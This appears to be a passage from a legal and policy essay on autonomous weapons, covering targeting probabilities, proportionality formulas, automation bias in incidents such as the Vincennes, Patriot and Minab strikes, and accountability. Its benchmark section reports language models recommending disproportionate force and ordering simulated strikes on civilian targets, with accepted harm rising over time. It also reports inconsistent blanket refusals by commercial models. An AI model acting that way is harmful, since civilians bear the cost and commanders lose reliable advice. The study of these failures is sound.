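| Share of contacts that are hostile | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that a flagged contact is hostile | 9% | 99.6% |
| Expected deaths from firing at it | 273 | 1.2 |
| Expected deaths from holding fire | 2.7 | 29.9 |

By this measure the program passes in the war zone and fails badly in the strait, with the same code and error rates. The result changes at the point where one contact in 100 is hostile. A legal review that tested only the detector would not reveal this difference, so someone has to estimate the share of hostile contacts wherever the ship goes.

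The programmers could have the system calculate *p* and fire only when it is above 91 per cent, but the system would still need an estimate of the traffic. If they gave it the war-zone estimate and the ship then sailed into the strait, the system would calculate *p* as 99.6 per cent when the correct figure was 9 per cent.

If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent mistakes also flagged the contact in the strait, the chance that the contact was hostile would rise from 9 to 99 per cent. But real sensors often make the same mistakes. Both may flag an airliner that has strayed off its route and is descending, for example.

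The 91 per cent threshold also depends on a human choice to count every life equally and leave out everything else, such as the risk of starting a war. Suppose one contact in 150 is hostile, so that a flagged contact is hostile about 87 per cent of the time. A program that counts lives equally holds fire. If the navy gives each of its sailors' lives twice the weight of a passenger's, the threshold falls to 83 per cent and the program fires. Someone may have chosen those weights years earlier, without any particular aircraft in mind.

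### Why the legal test is not this sum

The sum supports Sari's view that the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake. But the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target before they attack, and does not tell them to minimise expected deaths. If a captain is 92 per cent sure and has time to call the aircraft by radio, firing would lead to fewer expected deaths than holding fire, but the captain would break the law by firing without making the call.

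Proportionality also does not count the deaths of enemy soldiers, so an attack on a barracks may be lawful even if it kills hundreds of them and saves nobody. An air force may not bomb a town's inhabitants to end a war sooner, even if it correctly calculates that this would save lives overall. The military advantage may be the destruction of a bridge or a radar station, so "excessive" does not mean "more than the number of lives saved".

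The 99.6 per cent figure describes flagged contacts in the war zone as a group. If the state later claimed self-defence, a court following *Oil Platforms* would probably also want evidence about the particular aircraft, such as its wreckage or radio messages.

### Proportionality as a formula

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers try to turn the legal tests into a program. They start from NATO's procedure for choosing targets. Their hypothetical system lists the available attacks, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It discards attacks on unlawful targets, predicts the possible results of the others and weights each result by its probability. This gives each remaining attack one score for expected military advantage and another for expected civilian welfare.

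The system applies several tests to these scores:

- If several targets offer comparable advantage, it keeps the one that endangers civilians least, as Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires.
- It rejects attacks whose civilian harm is excessive for their advantage, with a coefficient *p* marking the limit.
- It looks for the attack with the highest ratio of advantage to harm.
- It removes attacks that fall short of the commander's goals or break a treaty on weapons.

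If more than one attack passes, the system ranks them by military advantage. If none does, no lawful attack would achieve the commander's goals.

Writing the tests out lets other people check them. The printed formula for proportionality, for example, mistakenly passes an attack if the advantage score is no greater than *p* times the civilian-welfare score. A more valuable target could therefore fail where a less valuable one passes, even if the civilian harm is the same. The accompanying text makes clear that Zurek and colleagues intend the opposite. A lawyer could find this mistake by reading one line, whereas a similar mistake in a trained network might show up only in testing.

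It is doubtful that the law requires commanders to choose the attack with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. Suppose one attack scores 100 for advantage and 2 for harm, while another scores 10 and 0.1. The second has the better ratio, 100 against 50, but achieves a tenth as much. The duty of precaution does not generally oblige commanders to give up nine-tenths of a lawful operation. The system would discard the smaller attack only if the commander had set a goal which that attack could not meet.

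Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that producing the scores is harder than applying the tests. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. The scores could come from a formula that people write or from a model trained on results that people have graded. Human judgement influences the system indirectly in both cases, and Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to human control. They also assume that the system can recognise lawful targets. An earlier paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental check of such a system.

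The model still improves on a fixed limit, such as Schmitt and Thurnher's one civilian death per tank, because the permitted harm can vary with the target's value.

The system deals with necessity only in part. It rejects attacks that achieve too little or do more harm than the alternatives, which resembles a test of military necessity. But it cannot determine whether a state needed to use force at all, because its options are all attacks. To judge necessity in self-defence, it would also have to score options such as a protest, a delay or a telephone call to the other government, and predict how that government would respond.

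### Language models and the laws of war

People can describe a situation to a language model in words and ask what the law allows, without first writing a formula. Researchers tested several models this way in 2025 and 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so the design of each test is more informative than its exact scores.

Models do well when they only have to recall a rule. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The average scores they list range from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and asks for the main constraint on it. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attackers must take feasible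 precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Models also recognise most requests for obvious crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts.

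Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, set a task closer to a commander's. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. Some scenarios involved human shields or military targets beside protected buildings. Recommendations by Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, complied with the law 92.0 per cent of the time, or 94.5 per cent when the model first reasoned step by step. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across the models.

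Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent of the time. Their results matter because a weapon that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries. When Li and colleagues compressed the models to run faster, compliance fell to as low as 7.5 per cent.

When Li and colleagues removed 60 per cent of the sentences describing a situation, even the best model's score for the quality of its military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.52. With so little information, the models often just compared the numbers of troops on each side, and did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification.

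The compliance scores depend on checklists. Three experts in military law broke each legal principle into items that other models could mark. The proportionality checklist used past cases to compare advantage with harm. Li and colleagues tested this method on 27 scenarios. Models that judged legality with the checklist agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.1 per cent without it. They marked 6.2 per cent of the lawful decisions as unlawful with the checklist and 20.0 per cent without it.

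The sample is small, but it suggests that these models applied a standard better once people had turned it into rules. The 92 per cent score measures how often a model's plan satisfied the experts' rules. An unusual case might depend on something the checklist left out.

A model that can state a rule correctly may still break it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked some civilian targets, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which shared the highest score in the test by Johns and colleagues. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The average civilian harm the models accepted, on a scale devised for the study, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test made up of separate questions would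 not detect this increase. Drinkall used general-purpose models, so versions adapted for military use might behave differently.

Models have similar trouble with human rights law. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that a model's analysis of proportionality was shallow and missed the Court's practical balancing. The model also drew vague conclusions where the Court had been firm. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenarios that human rights lawyers and other professionals had annotated, and overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577.

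### Discretion and answers that resemble it

Even if a future model could get all these questions right, it would not have discretion in the legal sense unless someone gave it the authority to choose. A lieutenant with poor judgement has discretion if the law and the lieutenant's orders leave a choice, but an adviser who has no power to decide lacks it, however brilliant. The laws of war give authority to states and people. If a weapon's software chooses between two lawful targets, a commander has let it make a choice that the law gave to the commander.

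In Lieblich and Benvenisti's view, an official must have authority and also consider the individual case. Testers could look for signs that a model does the latter by changing one fact in a scenario at a time. The model's answer should take account of refugees camped beside a radar, but it should stay the same if only the country's name changes. Some models that Li and colleagues tested did poorly by this measure. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to the companies' policies on sensitive topics.

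Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compare models with people more directly, though in civilian law. They surveyed 500 people and put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers generally resembled those of the people but varied much less. Almost all the models' answers to the landlord question were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that on some questions the models "treat a legal standard like a legal rule".

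This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the questions contained no facts about a particular landlord or tenant and the models were told not to give any reasoning. A person given so little information might also choose a familiar number. The direction of the differences between people and models is more worrying. The median answer for how long a government may detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days among people and 90 among models. Uniform answers could all be lawful if they fell within the range that the reasonable commander standard allows. But if models also favoured the state in targeting decisions, an army that relied on them might consistently accept more civilian harm than most commanders would.

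Lieblich and Benvenisti would also ask whether the model had reflected on its reasons. Testing its answers cannot prove that it had, but courts also have to infer a soldier's thoughts from what the soldier did and said.

The difference between a soldier and a model is clearer under the Israeli judgment, which left the defence of necessity open to a person who had to improvise in an emergency. A model may produce a new answer to an unforeseen emergency, but a court cannot convict or excuse the model. The officials who put it in the weapon were not improvising, so they would have to defend its use as a policy.

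## Whether human supervisors exercise real judgement

Officials who put a learned model into a weapon can have a person approve its strikes or stand ready to stop them. All three views of autonomous weapons leave some role for such a supervisor, but a supervisor who approves whatever the machine proposes adds little.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. People can also err by disbelieving a machine that is right. A good supervisor therefore has to know when to question the machine. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* makes the same argument about intelligence analysts.

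### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran also kept military aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

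Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official American investigation. His 1988 report found that the airliner had stayed in its assigned air corridor, transmitted a civilian identification code and climbed steadily, and that the ship's Aegis system had recorded all this correctly. One sailor reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airport, where it picked up another aircraft. Crew members then called out that the plane was descending towards them, although their consoles showed it climbing.

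Fogarty's team blamed stress, preoccupation with the gunboats and "unconscious distortion of data". They thought one officer had fitted the evidence to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew used some of that time to broadcast warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

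Automation bias explains little of this, since the crew trusted one another's reports over correct data from the computer. The displays made this mistake easier to make, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout during a battle.

Rogers had full power to refuse, because the ship would not fire at the aircraft without his order. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby American frigate that was not fighting the gunboats, also tracked the aircraft and judged it no threat. This suggests that a competent officer could have reached the right answer at the time, and that the battle made this harder for Rogers.

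### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries trusted their computers too much. A Patriot battery can track and classify aircraft and missiles by itself. In automatic mode, it also fires at those it classifies as threats unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near Kuwait's border with Iraq shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading towards them.

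The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for Iraq, and the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

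On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot units were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case it was real. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Standby had put a person back in the loop, but the officer did not realise that the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

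In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. The up to 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

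The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, was less hopeful. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that people are badly suited to watching a system that nearly always works and then intervening correctly on the rare occasion when it fails. More control would also have done little for the crew that fired on the Tornado unless they also had the missing communications equipment, because they had almost nothing to check the computer's output against.

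### Approving targets in Gaza

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because they thought a missile was on its way. Officers who choose targets for an air campaign often have longer, but they may have far more decisions to make.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Israeli targeting in Gaza in *'Lavender'*, an article for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about software called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to be members of armed groups. They alleged that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from checking a sample that the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

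If that rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. The check the officer described would have caught few of them. It could reveal that the software had picked a woman, but not that it had picked a man who belonged to no armed group. Spending ten minutes on the same check would have told the officer no more about whether a man was a militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

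The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but not necessarily on how long people took to check its output. The military described what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what they did under pressure to produce targets. The allegation rests on anonymous testimony and is unproven, though testimony from six officers is more persuasive than testimony from one. Records of when each name reached an officer, what the officer opened and when approval followed would help greatly to settle the matter.

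### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data, identifies the most important targets and helps choose the weapons to attack them.

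On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just begun sending the children home because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. O'Connor gives a total of 156, including 120 children, which matches the local Iranian prosecutor's count.

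#### What went wrong

The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Egypt Independent, evidence was emerging a week after the strike that American forces had hit the school by accident, partly because outdated intelligence identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. More recent evidence was available. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, almost three months before the strike, in which a wall separates the school from the compound and people are visible in front of the building.

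The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relates what three sources told CNN. They said officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it. If their account is correct, this part of the failure resembles the *Vincennes* more than the Patriot, because people went ahead despite software alerts that gave them reason to doubt the target.

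O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials also blame over-reliance on AI. The public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of outdated intelligence. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. It adds that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. GZERO Media cautions that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

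Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

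Amodei's statement about the final decision may be true, but it does not show that anyone exercised judgement about the school. Someone who approves a target from a file that labels it a naval base and does not mention the school makes the final decision without knowing the most important fact. Palantir's software could have worked as intended and still passed on an old mistake, much faster than before. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what militaries already do.

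#### Whether there was time to check

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This is not the time someone spent on each target, since several teams can work at once and planners can prepare a list long before a war. If checking a target against recent pictures took an analyst an hour, 125 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift.

The school was at a fixed site and was hit on a day the United States had chosen for its attack, so it seems unlikely that the crucial check had to be done in minutes. An American official told reporters that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. Another five minutes for the last person in the chain might have changed nothing if everyone earlier in the chain had accepted the old label.

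#### The state of the inquiry

In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the strike on an Iranian school after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that an official expected the investigation to take months and to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. In April investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine further what had happened. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

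The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings of the probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released them and had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

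In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building itself without properly verifying what the building was, and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. Because the mission based its reasoning on verification, a person's approval at the end of the process did not count as a defence.

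### Experiments on automation bias

Investigators of real incidents can rarely tell what people would have decided without the machine. Researchers can find this out in experiments by giving only some people advice, or by making the advice wrong on purpose.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, as well as gauges that they knew were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

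Holbrook and colleagues (2024) set a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their decisions. The researchers warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random. Participants still reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

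The result partly reflects how hard the task was, since the participants had seen each picture for only a moment and deferring to advice is reasonable when one is unsure. They were also civilians with nothing real at stake. But people approving strikes from a few seconds of unclear video may be just as unsure, and the advice they receive may be no better than the data behind it.

Knowing more about AI seems to help somewhat. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore increase military operators' confidence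 in the machine before it improves their judgement.

Few experiments have used serving soldiers doing their own jobs, so the size of these effects in a real command post is uncertain. There is little reason to assume that expertise removes them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found that automation bias affected experts as well as novices and that simple training or instructions did not prevent it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 later studies and reported that explanations from an AI system can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple.

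### When approval amounts to judgement

An approval is a judgement only if the person would have withheld it had the facts been different. Frequent refusals do not prove this. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a supervisor refuses 100 at random. The log would show a healthy-looking refusal rate of 10 per cent, but on average the supervisor would have refused 10 wrong targets and 90 right ones, and approved the other 90 wrong ones.

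#### Time

Too little time can make judgement impossible. The Tornado's attackers had about a minute, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing targets in the Iran war were "exceedingly small". These incidents strongly support setting a minimum time, but not any particular number of seconds. The 20 seconds alleged in Gaza would be plenty to decide whether a radar track is heading towards a ship, but far too little to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group.

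Extra time is useful only if the supervisor can learn something during it. Planners had nearly three months to look at the December picture of the school in Minab. In a missile attack, waiting may also kill the people the system protects.

#### Independent information

The best-supported measure is to give supervisors some way to check the machine against a source that does not share its mistakes. The Patriot crew had no way to do this. In Minab, a second analyst might have provided an independent check by looking at the December image, but not by reading the same old file.

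Making the information available is not enough. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had reliable gauges and often did not use them. It helps to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system. Measures that made people think first, such as asking for their own answer before showing the advice, reduced their reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. Participants also liked those measures least. The study is decent evidence for the general principle, though its task was very different from choosing military targets.

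A command could apply the principle by showing an officer recent pictures of a building, without the software's label, and asking what the building is. If the officer says "school" and the software's label is "naval base", somebody has to find out which is right. This check would be too slow for defending a ship but practical for a list of buildings that planners compile over months.

#### A real power to refuse

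A supervisor needs to be able to stop the strike, know which action will stop it, and be safe from punishment for a reasonable refusal. The F/A-18 shootdown shows how a confusing control can keep a supervisor from using a formal power to intervene. The software in Gaza allegedly produced targets for officers who were under pressure to approve them, and sources in the Minab case say that warnings were overridden for the sake of expediency. These accounts make it plausible that pressure from superiors matters as much as the design of the controls, but few experiments have tested whether military rank or discipline affects refusals.

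In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation-related errors than students who were not accountable for either. An army that asks officers to explain only their refusals, or counts only how many targets they approve, gives them an incentive to approve targets rather than to judge them accurately.

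A supervisor with the power to refuse can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the machine, and worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. A supervisor is therefore most useful for the parts of a decision that people do better, such as noticing that a supposed base has a playground.

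#### Workload

People watch a machine less well when they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants fly a simulator and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught about 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when watching the system was their only task. These results support giving one person fewer systems to watch, and they fit the contrast between the *Vincennes*, which was fighting gunboats, and the *Sides*, which was not.

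Even with a light workload, supervisors can miss errors if those errors are rare. In an experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A supervisor whose machine is right 99 per cent of the time is in much the same position as people searching for a target that appears in one picture in a hundred.

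Airports check that screeners are paying attention partly by inserting fake images of weapons into the pictures they see. An army could do the same with its approval software during exercises, adding targets that it knows to be schools or friendly aircraft and counting how many the supervisors reject. It would have to keep the test cases strictly separate from real operations. The results would show whether supervisors were judging targets or just approving them, and commanders could then send proposals more slowly until supervisors caught enough of the planted mistakes.

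## Whether a machine's use of force can be reviewed afterwards

Suppose the drone the officer sent to hunt tanks in the valley fires on a tractor pulling irrigation pipes and kills the family of four riding on it. The officer did not choose the tractor and learns of the strike only afterwards. To assess whether the strike was lawful, investigators need to know what happened, what information was available at the time and why the attacker acted. They also need someone who can answer for the result.

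Reviewers may find it easier to establish what happened than they would after a gunfight, because the drone carried a camera and a clock. The information available at the time was split between the officer, who had recent pictures of an empty valley, and the drone, whose camera may have recorded children on the trailer whom nobody saw until later.

The reasons for firing are harder to find. A soldier might explain that the pipes looked like a gun barrel, and investigators could check whether they did. If the drone works by fixed thresholds, as the Harpy does, investigators can ask the people who set the thresholds to justify them. If it uses a learned model, it fires when a long calculation produces a number above a limit, and even its engineers may not know which part of the picture raised the number.

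The officer, the commander who approved the mission, the engineers who trained the model and the state might each have to answer for the drone's strike under different rules, but the drone itself cannot be put on trial.

### Whether anyone is guilty of a war crime

A prosecutor would probably start with the war crime of attacking civilians. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how it would apply to autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I requires that the attack be wilful and that it kill or injure civilians. The Rome Statute requires that the attacker intentionally directed the attack at civilians, but not that anyone was hurt. The outcome therefore depends largely on the officer's state of mind.

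| The officer's state of mind | Wilful under Additional Protocol I? | Intentional under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the drone to attack farm vehicles in order to kill civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Wanted to destroy tanks, but was practically certain that the drone would hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Knew that the drone might well hit civilians, and accepted the risk | Yes, according to the ICRC's commentary and international tribunals | Disputed |
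| Never read the test results, which would have revealed the danger | No | No |

The dispute concerns recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Others argue that the word "intentionally" in the definition of the crime has its own meaning, which might include a person who foresees a likely result and accepts it. Many continental European legal systems treat that state of mind, known as *dolus eventualis*, as a form of intent.

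The difference between accepting a risk of hitting civilians and expecting to hit them matters more for autonomous weapons than for rifles, because people who launch autonomous weapons usually want to hit lawful targets and accept some risk that they will not. Suppose tests show a 2 per cent chance that a mission will end in a strike on civilians. An officer who has read the results knows the size of the risk, which makes recklessness easier to prove if the risk was unjustifiable. But the officer can truthfully deny expecting this mission to go wrong.

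The official who approves 1,000 such missions, however, can expect 20 strikes on civilians. If the missions are independent, the chance of no such strikes is about two in a billion. The official is therefore practically certain that civilians will die, though not on which missions. A prosecutor might argue that this counts as knowledge. A court would probably hesitate, because the crime concerns a particular attack and because a car manufacturer has the same kind of knowledge about people its customers will run over.

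Negligence is not enough for this crime under either treaty, though some countries punish it under their own criminal or disciplinary law. Even negligence can be hard to prove, because automation bias and confusing displays may have kept the officer from noticing the danger. Bo and colleagues suggest that weapons manuals could help. If a legal review found the drone safe only in open desert and the manual repeated this, the manual would be evidence that an officer who launched it over farmland knew of the danger.

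Lawyers disagree about whether a supervisor can commit the crime by watching the drone turn towards the tractor and failing to stop the attack. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, although a court may treat it as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians.

#### Commanders and developers

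Command responsibility looks more promising because it can hold military commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they did not know about but should have. Some scholars would apply this doctrine to machines, and some suggest that a commander could be negligent for failing to install an available update that made the weapon more accurate.

Command responsibility requires a crime that the commander failed to prevent. A drone cannot commit a crime, because it has no intent. If the officer who launched it had no criminal intent either, the doctrine does not apply. Some writers answer that an autonomous weapon resembles a subordinate, but states at the UN talks agreed in 2019 that people should not treat these weapons as if they were human. Command responsibility therefore works when soldiers deliberately misuse a weapon and their commander should have noticed, but not when a weapon hits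 a tractor by mistake and nobody had criminal intent.

Prosecutors could charge a developer with assisting a war crime. Under the Rome Statute they would have to prove that the developer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which would be very difficult if the developer was only careless. They would also have to connect work done in peacetime with a later war, although this would be easier if the developer had updated the software during the fighting.

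Responsibility is also spread among many people. One company may have labelled the training pictures, and another may have chosen a set with few tractors. Military testers may have approved the model for desert use, an officer may have set the firing threshold, and a commander may have moved the mission to farmland. Each relied on the others, and as Bo and colleagues point out, people who use weapons are entitled to assume that those before them acted in good faith. They might all have acted reasonably, or each might have been slightly careless, without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

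### State responsibility and war torts

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It is responsible for the conduct of its soldiers and officials, and of contractors who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not generally require that anyone acted intentionally or even carelessly. If the state has broken an obligation, it must stop, make full reparation and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not do so again.

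The obligation itself may still require a particular state of mind. The laws of war forbid making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks on them. On that reading, the strike on the tractor does not break this rule. The state may still have broken the rule against indiscriminate attacks or the duty to take precautions. A reviewer could also find that the state never carried out a proper legal review of the drone, without deciding which engineer or officer was at fault. Governments rarely complain about another state's poor reviews or training unless somebody has been hurt.

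Governments disagree about how the law treats malfunctions. Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, "including due to malfunction". The United States told the UN experts in 2021 that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment failure does not in itself violate the laws of war. The American view is reasonable for a rare failure that nobody could have foreseen, but if it covered every software error, a state could avoid responsibility by testing its weapons badly.

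In a 2016 article, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no court could convict anyone. She compared this with industrial accidents, which led courts to develop modern tort law, under which people who injure others may have to compensate them even if they committed no crime. She proposed "war torts", which would make states accountable for serious violations of the laws of war involving autonomous weapons, without the need to prove that a person was at fault. In 2022 she extended the proposal to all weapons, and argued that states should pay for the harm they cause civilians whether or not the attack was lawful.

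Under the later version, the tractor driver's relatives would have to show that the drone killed him, but not why its model classified the tractor as a tank. This is a considerable advantage when nobody can interpret the model. Having to pay for mistakes would also give the state a reason to reduce them.

The proposal's main weakness is that states would have to agree to it, and the states that use the most force would pay the most. Governments might also come to accept civilian deaths as long as they could pay the compensation. Somebody would still have to establish whose weapon caused the harm, which can be difficult when both sides use similar drones. A state that paid claims without asking what went wrong might repeat the mistake, so compensation would have to come with an investigation.

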